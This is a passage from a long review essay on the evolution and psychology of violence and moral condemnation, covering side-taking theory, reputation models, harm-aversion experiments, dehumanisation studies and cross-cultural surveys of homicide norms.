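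Their theory implies that people will judge others more strictly than themselves. Condemning someone else helps a person join the winning side, whereas obeying a rule means giving something up, which is worthwhile only if breaking the rule would bring trouble. In experiments by Daniel Batson and colleagues, participants assigned one pleasant and one unpleasant task between themselves and a stranger. They could flip a coin to decide, and although nearly all of them said afterwards that this was the right thing to do, only about half did it. About 90 percent of both groups gave themselves the pleasant task, so many of those who flipped the coin must have ignored the result. Young children similarly are eager to report their siblings' wrongdoing but not their own.

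People could also behave like this because their sincere conscience gives way to temptation. That would explain why participants took the better task, but it less easily explains why they flipped the coin first. They seem to have wanted to look or feel fair without giving up the better task. *Why Do We Hate Hypocrites* offers another explanation for people's readiness to condemn. It reports that people who condemn a bad act seem more moral than people who simply say that they behave well. If so, condemning others could improve a person's reputation even when there is no dispute to take sides in.

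DeScioli and Kurzban also object to theories that trace moral judgement to cooperation. In a standard thought experiment, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pushes a man off a footbridge into its path. About 90 percent of people say that pushing him is wrong, even though it would save the five. DeScioli and Kurzban argue that if moral judgement had evolved to help relatives or the group, it should favour pushing him. They think moral judgement focuses on the act because onlookers need something clear to agree on. A supporter of the cooperation theories could reply that people make better partners if others can trust them not to sacrifice a friend whenever that would save more lives.

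The side-taking theory fits the revenge case less well. DeScioli treats the duty to avenge a relative as an example of backing one's allies, which moral judgement is supposed to help people avoid. But for the clan this duty is a moral rule. A moral rule can therefore require people to side with their relatives, which starts the kind of fight that, according to the theory, such rules prevent.

### Norms that harm the group

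Onlookers who want to choose the same side can use almost any rule, as long as everyone knows it. DeScioli points out that a rule against stealing and a rule against refusing to share could settle a quarrel over food equally well, though in favour of different people. A group can therefore also adopt a rule that makes everyone worse off.

Salahshour (2022), in *Interaction between games give rise to the evolution of moral norms*, reaches a similar conclusion in a different way. In this model, people first choose whether to give up some of their own payoff to help someone. They then play a second game, knowing how their opponent behaved in the first. In some versions, the second game closely resembles hawk and dove. People can come to give way to those who helped and stand firm against those who did not. In one version, a player who stands firm against an opponent who gives way gets 5, and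 the opponent gets 1. Helping can therefore bring a net gain if it makes opponents give way.

People follow this norm out of self-interest, because it settles who should give way and so prevents damaging clashes. Whether it can evolve depends on how much the helper gives up, but not on how much others benefit. An act that harms the person who does it and benefits nobody could therefore spread in the same way. For example, young men might go on dangerous raids because their neighbours defer to them afterwards, even if the raids leave the whole group poorer and less safe. The model shows only that such a norm could spread, not that any real custom of raiding began this way.

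### When judgement and conduct come apart

Side-taking works only if people agree on whom to condemn. *Cooperation thrives when moral judgment matches moral conduct* (Peña, Garcia and Handfield, 2026) tests what kinds of agreement can last. Everyone in its model has a good or bad reputation. A strategy determines whether people cooperate, given their own reputation and their partner's. A norm determines whom observers call good, given both partners' reputations and actions. There are 16 possible strategies and 65,536 possible norms, and the paper examines all 1,048,576 combinations.

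The combinations that were both very stable and very cooperative formed a distinct cluster of 1,024. In all of them, people with good reputations cooperate with each other and refuse to cooperate with people who have bad reputations. Observers in all of them also call people good if they behave as the strategy requires and bad if they don't.

When people judge others by a different standard from the one they act on, newcomers with a different strategy can earn a good reputation at least as often as everyone else. Suppose people refuse to cooperate with known cheats but praise anyone who does. People who cooperate with everyone will then have excellent reputations, and under some conditions they will spread. Once they are common, cheats will have plenty of people to exploit.

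The most robust combinations also let people make amends. Someone with a bad reputation can regain a good one by cooperating with everyone, including others with bad reputations. In other stable combinations, someone with a bad reputation refuses to cooperate with anyone, and observers approve. Peña and colleagues compare this with honour cultures, in which people regain respect by being aggressive rather than apologising. These combinations are stable in games like hawk and dove, but not in every game where cheating is always the better choice for the individual. The comparison is loose, because people in the model cannot retaliate against the person who wronged them, and refusing to cooperate is not the same as violence.

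This result seems to conflict with DeScioli and Kurzban's view that people judge others more strictly than themselves. The difference may come from what other people can see. In the model, someone observes every interaction and the whole community learns the verdict, but Batson's participants could flip the coin in private. If both theories are right, people should be less hypocritical when they know that others can see what they do.

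### Predictions that could have failed

Since everyone knows that humans both kill and condemn killing, it is easy to devise a theory that fits both facts. A theory is more convincing if it also made a prediction that could have failed.

The self-domestication hypothesis would have been weakened if modern humans had the same neural crest genes as Neanderthals, but they do not. However, this difference supports any theory in which selection made humans less hot-tempered, whether through executions, shunning or women's choice of partners. Wrangham also claims that no other vertebrate plans the killing of a particular member of its own group. A single clear case of chimpanzees ambushing their own alpha would refute this. The killings at Ngogo do not count, because the chimpanzee community there had already split in two.

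The parochial altruism model also made predictions that could fail, and about half of them did.

The evidence counts against rivals of the side-taking theory more than it supports the theory itself. Some psychologists think that people refuse to kill one person to save five because "never kill" is a good rule of thumb for protecting others. If so, people should be most reluctant to kill a relative. But Kurzban and colleagues found that people said they were more willing to kill one brother to save five brothers than to kill one stranger to save five strangers. This is a problem for the rule-of-thumb theory, although people may not do what they say they would in an imagined case. The finding does little to show that moral judgement evolved for choosing sides. And since the side-taking theory allows almost any rule, it does not predict that so many societies would forbid killing a neighbour.

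Peña and colleagues predict that people will hold others to the same standard they follow themselves, and propose testing this in experiments. The hawk-dove game with a penalty is the hardest to refute, because *k* can be chosen to fit any level of violence from 20 percent hawks down to none. Researchers could test it properly by measuring the prize, the harm from injury and the penalty separately, and then checking whether the share of hawks matches the formula.

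## Do people commit violence against their morals or because of them?

Evolutionary theories can explain why people condemn other people's violence. But someone who condemns violence may also commit it, and researchers disagree about what happens in that person's mind. One possibility is a lapse, in which the person thinks the violence is wrong but gives in to anger, fear or the hope of gain. Another is an exemption, in which the person accepts the norm against violence but thinks it does not cover this victim or situation. Or the person may see the violence as a moral duty.

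| | Guilt | Concealment | View of the victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lapse | Guilt once the anger or temptation has passed | Hides the act even from friends | Someone who did not deserve it |
| Exemption | Little guilt while the exemption still seems convincing | Little need to hide the act from people who accept the exemption | Someone who matters less, or whom it is easier not to think about |
| Duty | Pride or relief, but guilt or shame for failing to act | Open about it among people who share the norm | Someone who deserves it or has to answer for a wrong |

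These signs are easy to misread. Almost anyone who has killed will hide it from the police, so it is more revealing if they also hide it from family and friends. People may feel no guilt about violence because they thought they were exempt from the norm against it, because they thought it was their duty, or because they are psychopaths who never cared about the norm. People also tend to judge themselves less strictly than they judge others, so someone who lashed out in a temper may later sincerely believe that the victim deserved it.

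### The aversion to hurting people

If violence is often a lapse, people should normally feel some resistance to it. In *Simulating Murder*, Cushman, Gray and colleagues (2012) looked for this resistance by asking volunteers to perform violent acts they knew were fake. The volunteers hit a man's false shin with a hammer, smashed a rubber hand with a rock, fired a replica gun in the man's face, drew a rubber knife across his throat and smacked a lifelike baby doll against a table. A second group watched someone else do the same. A third made similar but harmless movements, such as hammering an imaginary nail.

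Cushman and colleagues measured how much people's blood vessels constricted, a sign of stress. Before the action, the measure rose by an average of 75 units in people about to perform a violent act, 34 in people about to watch one and 29 in people about to do something harmless. If sympathy for the victim were the only cause, performing and watching should have been equally stressful. The researchers conclude that people are also averse to the action itself. The psychologist James Blair had suggested that children could develop this aversion by pushing or hitting others and seeing them cry, until eventually the movement alone feels bad. On that account the aversion is at least partly learned, even if children are born disliking the sound of crying.

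It is less clear how much violence this aversion prevents. Only one of the 108 volunteers refused to do any of the actions, though the rest knew that nobody would get hurt. In another experiment, Cushman and colleagues asked people how acceptable it would be to throw someone off an overloaded lifeboat to save the others. Those whose blood vessels constricted more during a stressful arithmetic task tended to find it less acceptable. The correlation was modest (−0.31, where 0 is no relationship and −1 a perfect inverse one), came from only 51 people, and disappeared when they had to answer yes or no.

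In *Harm to others outweighs harm to self in moral decision making*, Crockett, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2014) had participants choose between different amounts of money for themselves and different numbers of real, painful electric shocks, which went either to themselves or to an anonymous stranger. Most people gave up more money to spare the stranger a shock than to spare themselves one.

A simple formula describes such choices. Suppose one option brings Δ*m* more money than the other but also Δ*s* more shocks. Its extra value to the person choosing is

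(1 − *κ*)Δ*m* − *κ*Δ*s*

where *κ*, between 0 and 1, measures how much the person minds the shocks. People take the money if the result is above zero, so the lowest price at which they will accept a shock is *κ*/(1 − *κ*) units of money. Someone with a *κ* of 0.5 for their own pain and 0.6 for a stranger's would take a shock for 1 unit but want 1.5 units to give the stranger one. *Modeling Morality in 3‐D* explains that a model with separate values for oneself and for others fitted people's choices best.

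People do mind hurting strangers, but they will do it for enough money. In a hypothetical version of the task, in *Prosocial Behavior Is Associated With Transdiagnostic Markers of Affective Sensitivity*, participants chose fewer shocks in 46 percent of trials when the shocks were for a stranger and 37 percent when they were for themselves. This means that in more than half the trials they chose more shocks for the stranger in exchange for money. Volz and colleagues (2017), in *Harm to self outweighs benefit to others in moral decision making*, confirmed that people give up money to spare others pain, but found them unwilling to suffer pain so that others could benefit. The extra concern for strangers seems to be about not harming them rather than general selflessness.

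How people see the choice also matters. In *Oxytocin restores context-specific hyperaltruistic preference*, Zhang, Ni and Li (2025) gave 80 people a version of the task in which they sometimes hurt the stranger to avoid losing money rather than to gain it. Their extra concern for the stranger disappeared when they were avoiding a loss. In a second experiment, a nasal spray of oxytocin, a hormone involved in social bonding, restored that concern and made people more likely to think of the task as harming someone. Perhaps people who are protecting what they already have do not feel that they are profiting from another person's pain, in which case what looks like a lapse may begin with a small exception to their moral rules.

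### Marshall's claim about soldiers

Many writers believe the aversion to killing is strong enough to stop soldiers from firing at an enemy who is trying to kill them. The claim comes from S. L. A. Marshall, a US Army historian in the Second World War. According to American Heritage, Marshall wrote in *Men Against Fire* (1947) that no more than a fifth of American infantrymen in combat, and often only 15 percent, ever fired their weapons. He thought that a normal person has an inner resistance to killing and will avoid it whenever possible.

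Historians distrust the figure and the explanation. Marshall said he had interviewed more than 600 infantry companies soon after they fought. Engen (2011), in *S.L.A. Marshall and the Ratio of Fire*, repeats the historian Roger Spiller's objection that Marshall did not have time for that many interviews. By Marshall's own estimate of how long each one took, they would have continued until well after the war ended, and they did not. Witnesses also said he never collected such data systematically.

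Even if the figure were right, it would not show that most men were unable to kill. Marshall rarely stayed with a company for more than a few days, so at best he knew who had fired in one action. If a fifth of the men fired in each battle, selected at random each time, about two-thirds of the company would have fired at least once after five battles.

Soldiers may also hold their fire for many other reasons. They may be terrified or exhausted, see no target, have an unspoken truce with the enemy, or be following orders. Canadian soldiers, who fought the same enemy as the Americans with similar equipment, were trained to hold their fire until it would be effective, because shooting early wasted ammunition and gave away their position. Engen found that Canadian officers reporting on infantry fire complained of too much shooting and never of too little. Some American reports describe soldiers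 failing to fire, so Marshall may have noticed something real, but nothing in his evidence shows that the cause was a reluctance to kill.

History News Network quotes Spiller's view that historians accepted Marshall's figure out of "intellectual sloth", because it seemed to offer insight into the hidden world of combat. The figure is still influential. Cushman and colleagues write that soldiers often miss on purpose, citing Dave Grossman, a retired officer. According to Engen, Grossman's work relies on Marshall's numbers. The laboratory evidence for an aversion to harming people does not depend on this claim and is more convincing without it.

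### Moral disengagement

The psychologist Albert Bandura asked instead how people with ordinary consciences can do terrible things without feeling bad about themselves. He argued that people keep their moral standards but "disengage" them, so that the standards do not apply to what they are doing.

Bandura described eight ways people avoid condemning themselves for acts that violate their own moral standards. An officer whose troops burn down a village could use all of them. He might tell himself that burning it will bring peace sooner (moral justification), call it "clearing the area" (euphemistic labelling) and point out that the enemy has done worse (advantageous comparison). He might say that he was obeying orders (displacement of responsibility) and that hundreds of others took part (diffusion of responsibility). He might avoid finding out how many people died (disregard or distortion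 of consequences). He might also blame the villagers for sheltering rebels (attribution of blame) and think of them as animals (dehumanisation).

Some of these methods would work partly by avoiding the aversion that Cushman and colleagues measured. As they point out, signing an order for torture or pressing a button to release a bomb feels nothing like hitting someone, so these acts may not cause the same distress even if the person knows what will follow.

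Moral justification differs from the rest because it gives the officer a reason to burn the village as well as an excuse. If he adopts the reason to quiet his conscience, he is exempting himself from his morals, but if he would not have burned the village without it, he is acting on something closer to a duty. An outsider may find it very hard to tell which is true, and the officer may not know either.

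Dehumanisation has received the most attention. In an early experiment by Bandura and colleagues (1975), people behaved more aggressively towards a group after hearing it described as a "rotten, animalistic bunch". But that description is also an insult, so it may have made people dislike the group without making them think of its members as less than human. *Dehumanization and mass violence* reports little direct evidence either way for mass killing, although perpetrators often talk about their victims as if they were not human.

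### Virtuous violence

In *Why are people violent?* (2014), the first chapter of their book *Virtuous Violence*, the anthropologist Alan Fiske and the psychologist Tage Rai argue that most people who hurt or kill someone feel at the time that it is right, and so don't need to excuse it to themselves. Their examples include revenge, honour killing, corporal punishment, torture and genocide. They are explaining what motivates violent people, and they themselves judge most violence to be immoral.

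On their theory, people use violence to make a relationship what they think it ought to be. *Violence is morally motivated to regulate social relationships*, the book's second chapter, describes four basic kinds of relationship that Fiske believes people use in all cultures. In communal sharing, people treat what belongs to the group as everyone's. Authority ranking relates superiors to inferiors. Equality matching keeps things even, as when friends take turns, and market pricing uses proportions, such as wages for hours worked. Each has a matching moral motive: unity, hierarchy, equality or proportionality. A father who beats a disobedient son might be enforcing hierarchy, while a man who takes a life for a life is restoring equality.

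Initiation is one of Fiske and Rai's clearer cases, and neither a moral lapse nor an exemption from moral rules explains it well. In some traditional societies, relatives and friends put a girl through a painful ceremony to make her a woman. Knight (2015), in a review of *Virtuous Violence*, explains that Fiske and Rai count this as violence because the pain is deliberate and she is supposed to remember it. They do not count Jewish circumcision, since its purpose is not to cause pain. The people who hurt the girl may love her, and they need not think of her as less than human or outside their moral community. The ceremony is meant to bring her further into that community.

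Armed robbery is a harder case because it seems to be violence for money. Fiske and Rai think a robber who shoots someone is more likely to be trying to raise his standing among his peers, get even with rivals or put right what he sees as an injustice. They point out that robbery is a dangerous and inefficient way to make money.

### Do people dehumanise those they want to punish?

If people commit violence because they believe it is their moral duty, we would expect them to want a victim who can deserve it and understand why it is happening. Dehumanising the victim would defeat that purpose, but it should make violence easier for people who are exempting themselves from their morals.

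In *Dehumanization increases instrumental violence, but not moral violence*, Rai, Valdesolo and Graham (2017) tested these predictions in five online experiments with Americans. They define instrumental violence as harming someone to achieve something else, and moral violence as harming someone who seems to deserve it. They measured dehumanisation by how much participants thought the victims could plan, feel pain and have emotions such as love and anger.

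In the first experiment (187 people), participants who saw less of a mind in sweatshop workers and laboratory animals were more likely to approve of buying sweatshop goods and experimenting on animals (a correlation of −0.39). Approval of executing murderers and killing enemy soldiers was unrelated to how much of a mind participants saw in them (−0.01). In the second experiment (101 people), participants answered questions about drone strikes. When the question mentioned the deaths of Iraqi civilians, people who saw less of a mind in the civilians approved of the strikes more (−0.34). When it mentioned the deaths of terrorists, approval was not significantly related to how people saw the terrorists' minds.

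The third experiment (363 people) asked participants to imagine breaking a stranger's thumb, either for $2 million or because he recruited poor young women into prostitution. Some read that he was called John and was ambitious and imaginative but also high-strung and insecure. Others read only that he was a man. On a scale from 1 to 7, willingness to hurt him for money averaged 3.90 for John and 4.64 for the nameless man. Willingness to punish him was about the same, at 4.13 for John and 4.04 for the nameless man. However, the evidence that the description mattered more for money than for punishment was only marginal (*p* = 0.086).

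The last two experiments tested the reverse effect, whether thinking about violence changes how people see the victim. In one (352 people), participants who imagined pricking a stranger's finger for $10 rated his mental abilities lower than those who did not imagine it (3.91 against 4.46 out of 5). Imagining it as a punishment for cruelty did not lower the rating. In the other (362 people), the stranger was asleep, so everyone rated his mental abilities low. But participants who imagined punishing him rated them higher than those who did not (3.60 against 2.98), as if they wanted him to be able to understand.

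These last results are the most persuasive, because the researchers assigned the motives at random and the difference between the money and punishment motives was statistically clear. The first experiment is weaker evidence about violence, because buying a cheap shirt is not intentional physical harm, and people who think animals feel little have an obvious reason to accept animal experiments. All five experiments measured attitudes or imagined acts, and a pinprick is much less serious than murder.

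Bastian, Denson and Haslam found that dehumanisation does accompany moral anger. In three studies in *The Roles of Dehumanization and Moral Outrage in Retributive Justice* (2013), people who felt more anger, disgust or contempt towards criminals also dehumanised them more, with correlations between 0.21 and 0.37. But the link may come more from thinking badly of criminals than from thinking them less human. *Attribution of undesirable character traits, rather than trait-based dehumanization, predicts punishment decisions* (2024) supports that explanation.

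Landry, Ghezae and colleagues (2025), in *The Uniquely Powerful Impact of Explicit, Blatant Dehumanization*, tried to separate dehumanisation from dislike. They combined existing studies covering 128,022 participants. Support for violence correlated at 0.35 with dehumanisation and 0.16 with dislike. When they put both into one statistical model, dehumanisation still predicted support for violence and dislike no longer did. Many of the older studies measured dislike only as cold feelings, so the researchers also surveyed 3,773 people about hatred, disgust and beliefs that the other group was immoral. The respondents included Russians and Ukrainians during their war and Israelis and Palestinians a month after the attacks of 7 October 2023. In all seven samples, the more people dehumanised the other group, the more likely they were to support extreme violence, even after accounting for these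 other attitudes.

People who call their enemies animals could be speaking figuratively, so Landry and colleagues went back to 1,180 people who had rated the other group well below fully human and asked what they had meant. Fifty-nine percent said they meant the rating literally.

They also ran an experiment with 753 Americans, some of whom read an article and watched videos in which Russian soldiers expressed remorse about invading Ukraine. These participants dehumanised and disliked Russian soldiers less, and their support for war crimes against the soldiers was 0.59 points lower on a seven-point scale. In a statistical analysis, the change in dehumanisation accounted for most of the difference in support, but the analysis cannot prove which attitude changed first.

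The two teams disagree less than it seems because they measured different things. Rai and colleagues asked whether people recognise a victim's mind, while Landry and colleagues asked whether people openly deny that a group is fully human. A person can believe that an enemy plans, suffers and understands, and also that he is too depraved to count as a proper human being. Landry and colleagues argue that this belief can make killing him seem morally necessary, in which case the killing would seem both exempt from the usual moral rules and a duty. In the older studies, dehumanisation was most strongly related to support for violence when the targets were wartime enemies or people who had broken moral norms. So Rai and colleagues have good evidence that people can want to punish someone without ignoring his mind, but not that moral violence is free of dehumanisation in every sense.

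### Objections to Fiske and Rai

Knight complains that Fiske and Rai "lump together a vast range of practices", and the word "moral" does cover a great deal in their theory. Almost any violence changes a relationship, so if changing a relationship to suit oneself were enough, nearly all violence would be moral by definition. Their defence is that violence is moral only if the person is trying to make the relationship what it ought to be, not just more convenient. That distinction is real, but it is difficult to apply to chimpanzees. Yet they extend the idea of regulating relationships to other primates in *Evolutionary, philosophical, legal, psychological, and research implications*, citing captive chimpanzees that attack others for being stingy with food.

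Prinz's test is stricter. It counts a duty as moral only if people would feel ashamed of failing in it themselves and would blame others who failed in it. The duty of revenge passes. A robber who wants his friends' respect might be ashamed to back out, but he probably does not think that everyone in his position ought to rob. By this standard, a social motive such as wanting respect is not always a moral one.

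Another difficulty is that much of the evidence comes from perpetrators, who have good reason to present themselves well. A man who hit his wife in a rage may say afterwards that she had to learn respect. Fiske and Rai reply that people feel justified when they act and do not only make excuses later. They also point out that third parties often praise violence and that victims sometimes accept it as right. This is a better argument, since an onlooker has less to excuse, but praise shows only that the community has a norm that permits or requires the violence, not that this particular man acted because of it. Better evidence would be that he acted when it was dangerous and unprofitable, or that he suffered when he could not act, as did the man Darwin describes who wasted away until he had avenged his wife.

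Violence for profit is the most obvious exception. In *The prevailing wisdom*, Fiske and Rai accept that people usually have several motives at once, so a robber can want both money and respect. They also say that their claim that most violence is morally motivated would be false if psychopaths, who largely lack moral emotions, committed most of it. But the experiments with shocks show that ordinary people can also hurt others for money. Rai's later work with Valdesolo and Graham treats instrumental violence as a separate kind, which people may commit while thinking it wrong. This is more plausible than finding a moral motive behind every robbery. It also leaves little support for the claim about "most" violence, because a long list of morally motivated practices does not show what share of all violent acts they make up.

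### Moral conviction and political violence

A moral conviction is a belief about right and wrong that a person regards as objectively true and binding on everyone. *The Dark Side of Moral Conviction* (Decety, Cohen and Cao, 2025) reviews evidence that such convictions can make violence more acceptable. In one study, American students said how strongly they felt about issues such as abortion rights. Later, in a brain scanner, they rated how appropriate the violence was in photographs of protests. Their ratings depended on how strong their convictions were and whether the protesters seemed to share them. When the protesters were on the student's side, activity in brain regions that respond to rewards rose with the strength of the conviction and with how appropriate the violence seemed.

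In another study, researchers scanned the brains of Pakistani supporters of a jihadist group. The more willing the supporters said they were to fight and die for a religious or political cause, the more activity there was in a region that registers value and the less there was in a region involved in deliberation. Decety and colleagues take this to mean that people do not weigh what they might gain and lose when they make such commitments.

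These studies fit the duty explanation, since people generally do not find their own moral lapses rewarding. But the same brain regions also respond to food and money, so a scan cannot distinguish a sense of duty from a strong desire. The participants were also judging photographs or answering questions, so the studies did not observe anyone committing violence.

Evidence from real events has other problems. An analysis of 18 million tweets from the 2015 protests against police brutality in Baltimore found more arrests in the hours after people had posted more moral language. Moral language may have encouraged violence, or news of clashes may have led to both angry posts and further arrests. Arrests also depend on what the police do. Conviction probably makes people more willing to act on whatever norm they hold, including one that demands violence. But strong conviction need not lead to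 violence, since committed pacifists have it too, and Decety and colleagues accept that it also gives people the courage to oppose injustice.

### Which explanation fits which violence

The lapse explanation best fits reactive aggression, such as a punch that someone regrets the next morning. It also fits a theft that turns violent when the thief panics. The aversion to harming others is real but limited, so strong anger or a large enough reward can overcome it.

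Exemption best explains violence at a distance and long-running violence for gain, such as slavery. It also helps explain why bystanders allow atrocities. Rai and colleagues suggest that by comparing Jews to rats, the Nazis may have mainly reduced the German public's sympathy for the victims, rather than made Nazi officials hate them more.

Duty is a plausible explanation for vengeance, punishment and painful initiations, where people act openly and the community despises those who refuse. Wars and genocides are likely to involve duty, indifference and loss of self-control. One man may volunteer because he thinks his country is in the right, another may sign transport orders without thinking about the passengers, and a third may shoot a prisoner in a rage and never speak of it.

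In the revenge case, the first killing might well have been a lapse, for example if two men quarrelled and one drew a knife. The revenge looks like a duty, since the brother does not hide it from his clan and would be ashamed not to do it. But Rai and colleagues' definition of moral violence does not quite fit, because it requires a victim who seems to deserve the harm, and the man the brother kills may have had nothing to do with the first death.

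The brother may think that the whole clan is guilty, so any member can answer for the killing. Or he may think that the norm against killing protects only his own people, so an outsider's death is an acceptable way to avenge it. In the second case, an exemption from the norm would allow him to fulfill a duty. The Nuba rule of matching the dead by sex and age suggests that avengers do not always think their victims worth less, because one life can make up for another only if the two are of similar value, as Fiske and Rai's idea of equality matching would predict.

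Fear or pity can also override a duty to be violent, which may be one reason Gould found so little vengeance in Corsica. Some of the men who stayed at home may have rejected the custom. Others may have believed they ought to kill but been unable to bring themselves to do it, in which case they went against their morals by not killing.

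## Do all societies condemn the same violence, and how does that change?

The duty to avenge a brother is common but far from universal. *Is It Good to Cooperate?* (Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse, 2019) reports that Ericksen and Horton found kin vengeance to be legitimate in 90 of 168 societies (54 percent) and a moral duty in 38 (23 percent). The Broadstreet article's figure of 90 percent may come from misreading the 90 societies as a percentage. A ban on killing a neighbour is a better candidate for a universal norm, and researchers have looked for such a ban in criminal codes and anthropologists' reports.

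### Murder in the law

Mikhail (2009), in *Is the Prohibition of Homicide Universal?*, used evidence from comparative criminal law. Mikhail, who defends the idea of an innate moral grammar, has argued elsewhere that bans on murder are universal or nearly so, and that legal systems generally distinguish between killing on purpose and killing by accident.

A ban on "murder" means little by itself, because murder is killing that the law does not allow. A state could permit duels and the killing of slaves and still ban murder. Garvey (2018), in *The evolution of morality and its rollback*, points out that some people count abortion, war or killing animals as murder and others do not. A ban has more content if the law forbids intentional killing in general and requires anyone who kills to have a justification, such as self-defence, or an excuse, such as insanity. A society could lack that rule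 and leave the families concerned to deal with each killing.

Agreement among modern criminal codes is also weaker evidence than the number of countries suggests. Many countries took their codes from Britain, France or another colonial power, so the same rule in a hundred codes may go back to a handful of originals. Anthropologists call this Galton's problem. Surveys that include societies without written law are less affected by it. Edward Westermarck published one in 1906 and concluded that all peoples prohibit homicide, according to a table of earlier research that Curry and colleagues compiled. He attributed this to evolved moral emotions and a common human nature. He thought moral codes differ because of people's circumstances, religious beliefs and how far they extend their concern for others.

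### Seven kinds of cooperation

Curry and colleagues attempted a more systematic test. They think morality is a collection of inherited and invented solutions to problems of cooperation. Using game theory, they identified seven kinds of cooperative behaviour: helping relatives, helping one's group, repaying favours and injuries, being brave, respecting superiors, dividing disputed goods and leaving other people's property alone. They predicted that people everywhere would think all seven morally good.

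They collected 3,460 paragraphs from an archive of anthropologists' reports on 60 societies around the world and recorded whether each paragraph presented any of the seven behaviours as good or bad. Of the 962 judgements they found, 961 were positive. The exception came from the Chuuk of Micronesia, who could admire open stealing because it showed that the thief was not afraid. But seven other paragraphs showed that the Chuuk also approved of respecting property.

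This near-perfect score is weaker evidence than it looks, because the instructions allowed coders to count the mere mention of "property rights" or "family loyalty" as approval, and two of the three coders had helped develop the theory. Many reports also lacked evidence on some of the behaviours. Curry and colleagues found approval of respecting property in 54 societies but approval of dividing disputed goods in only nine, and the average society had evidence for 4.4 of the seven behaviours. They can fairly claim to have found no society that rejects any of the seven, but they did not find approval of all seven in every society.

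Curry and colleagues did not directly test a ban on killing. Killing is not one of the seven behaviours, and their listed search terms include "revenge" and "coward" but not "kill" or "murder". Their coding guide counts some violence as cooperation. It gives avenging a relative's death as an example of helping family, and going to war to defend one's group as an example of helping the group. If the anthropologist in the revenge case had written that the brother did his duty by killing, the coders would have counted this as support for the theory.

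The psychologist Paul Bloom raised a related objection in a comment published with the research. He suspects that walking up to a stranger and punching them in the face would get someone in trouble in any community in the world, and that the rule against doing so may be closer to the core of morality than bravery or property. Curry and colleagues replied that harm has no fixed moral value. They predict that people will condemn harm when it undermines cooperation, as battery does, approve of it when it supports cooperation, as punishment does, and be neutral about it in some contests, such as rivalry over mates. This fits the revenge case better than a general rule against hitting does. But almost any violence that a community approves of supports cooperation among some people, so the prediction needs to be more specific before evidence could disprove it.

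*Moral universals* (Alfano, Cheong and Curry, 2024) extended the survey to 256 societies by using a computer to search the reports for words associated with each of the seven behaviours. It found most of the seven in most societies and in every region, with minor differences between regions and between ways of making a living. The results agreed with the earlier coding by hand. A computer can cover far more text than a person, but by counting words it can easily miss whether a passage praises or condemns revenge. The study also used the same categories as before, so its larger sample is no better a test of whether a ban on killing is universal.

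Even if all societies share these values, they can disagree about violence because they rank them differently. Curry and colleagues had the impression that revenge was an overwhelming obligation in some societies, while in others keeping the group united came first. Two clans could both value loyalty to a brother and peace with the neighbours, yet one would send a man to kill in revenge and the other would hold him back.

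### Killings that communities approve

Many communities have accepted the killing of some newborns. Martin Daly and Margo Wilson, in *Homicide* (1988), found that these killings usually happened when the baby was deformed or very ill, the mother could not raise it, or her husband was not the father. In the Roman Empire, killing a newborn became a capital crime only in 374.

Headhunting is harder for outsiders to understand. Older Ilongot men in the Philippines told the anthropologist Renato Rosaldo that grief made them so angry that they wanted to kill, and that cutting off a victim's head and throwing it away let them throw away their anger. The victim did not have to be responsible for the death they were grieving. Rosaldo thought this explanation too simple until his wife, the anthropologist Michelle Rosaldo, died in an accident during fieldwork in 1981 and he felt a similar rage.

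These cases rule out a universal norm against all killing, but they are compatible with one against killing members of one's own community without a reason that the community accepts. Ilongot headhunters killed outsiders, and some peoples who practised infanticide did not regard a baby as a member of the community until it had a name. But each community decides who its members are and which reasons it accepts, so two societies could share this norm and still disagree about nearly every actual killing.

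### Intentions and distance

People can also agree that an act is wrong but disagree about what makes it worse. In 2016, Clark Barrett and colleagues compared judgements in ten societies, eight small-scale and two Western. They used stories about acts such as theft, hitting someone and poisoning a water supply, and varied whether the person had acted on purpose. People in all ten societies took intentions or mitigating circumstances into account, but to widely varying degrees. Intentions mattered a great deal in Los Angeles and very little on the Fijian island of Yasawa.

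This challenges the view that the distinction between murder and accidental killing is equally important everywhere. It also helps explain some feuds, since a clan that cares mainly about the loss of a man may demand a life even for an accident. However, a community can have practical reasons to ignore intentions, which are hard to prove and easy to lie about. People might therefore disregard intentions when deciding on compensation but still think worse of someone who killed deliberately.

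Fessler, Barrett and colleagues (2015), in *Moral parochialism and contextual contingency across seven societies*, tested whether people judge wrongs less severely when they are distant in time or place. They read seven stories to 237 adults in five small-scale societies, a Ukrainian village and two cities in California. In one story a man beat his wife without provocation, and in another a man raped a woman he did not know. None of the seven stories involved killing. Participants rated each act from extremely bad to extremely good. They then rated it three more times, supposing first that a local authority had said it was not bad, then that it had happened long ago, and then that it had happened far away in another society.

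In all seven societies, people judged the acts less bad if they had happened long ago or far away. An authority's approval had the same effect in four of the seven. Fessler and colleagues had predicted this on evolutionary grounds. Condemning someone can improve the condemner's reputation and deter attacks, but mostly among people who know the offender, so people gain little from getting angry about a stranger in another country. The results count against Turiel's view that people think moral rules apply everywhere and regardless of authority. *Moral parochialism and causal appraisal of transgressive harm* reports a similar pattern in Seoul and Los Angeles.

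The method probably exaggerates the effect somewhat, because the analysis included only acts that participants had first rated as bad or extremely bad, which left later ratings more room to become milder than harsher. Participants could also rate an act as less bad without finding it acceptable. Still, the pattern suggests that a person can sincerely believe rape or beating is wrong everywhere and care much less when the victims are far away.

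### Who may be killed in war

Wartime enemies are often outsiders, so their treatment is a good test of how far a norm against killing extends. Basava (2025), in *Social complexity is not strongly predictive of indiscriminate killing of wartime enemies*, compared 73 societies using anthropological, historical and archaeological records. Basava divided enemies into eight categories by sex and age (infants, children, younger adults and older adults) and counted how many each society tended to kill. A society that killed only young men scored 1, and one that killed everybody scored 8. Societies with ambiguous records or varying practices received a range. The Aleut of Alaska scored 6 to 8, because their raiders often killed everyone in a village but sometimes took wives or slaves.

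The ranges for thirty-three of the societies reached 8, so at least sometimes they killed people of every age and both sexes. Thirteen societies' ranges went down to 1, and only two never went above 1.

Basava found little support for either of two views about how states changed war. Some scholars think war became more restrained as states replaced small groups of raiders with professional armies, while others think states became more ruthless as they conquered their neighbours. Social complexity, measured by population, levels of government and centralisation, had an estimated effect close to zero (−0.13 on the eight-point scale, with a 95 percent interval from −0.83 to 0.58). Societies with formal armies seemed to kill slightly fewer categories of people, and expanding societies about one more (1.04, from −0.21 to 2.20), but both intervals included zero. The evidence for a difference was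 strongest for expansion.

Complexity could still make a difference. The societies were not a random sample, most of the descriptions date from the past few centuries, and Basava left out wars between nation-states from the First World War onwards. Keith Otterbein had earlier surveyed 42 societies and found that centralised ones were more likely to kill women and children. But Basava would probably have found any strong, steady trend towards mercy or cruelty as societies grew.

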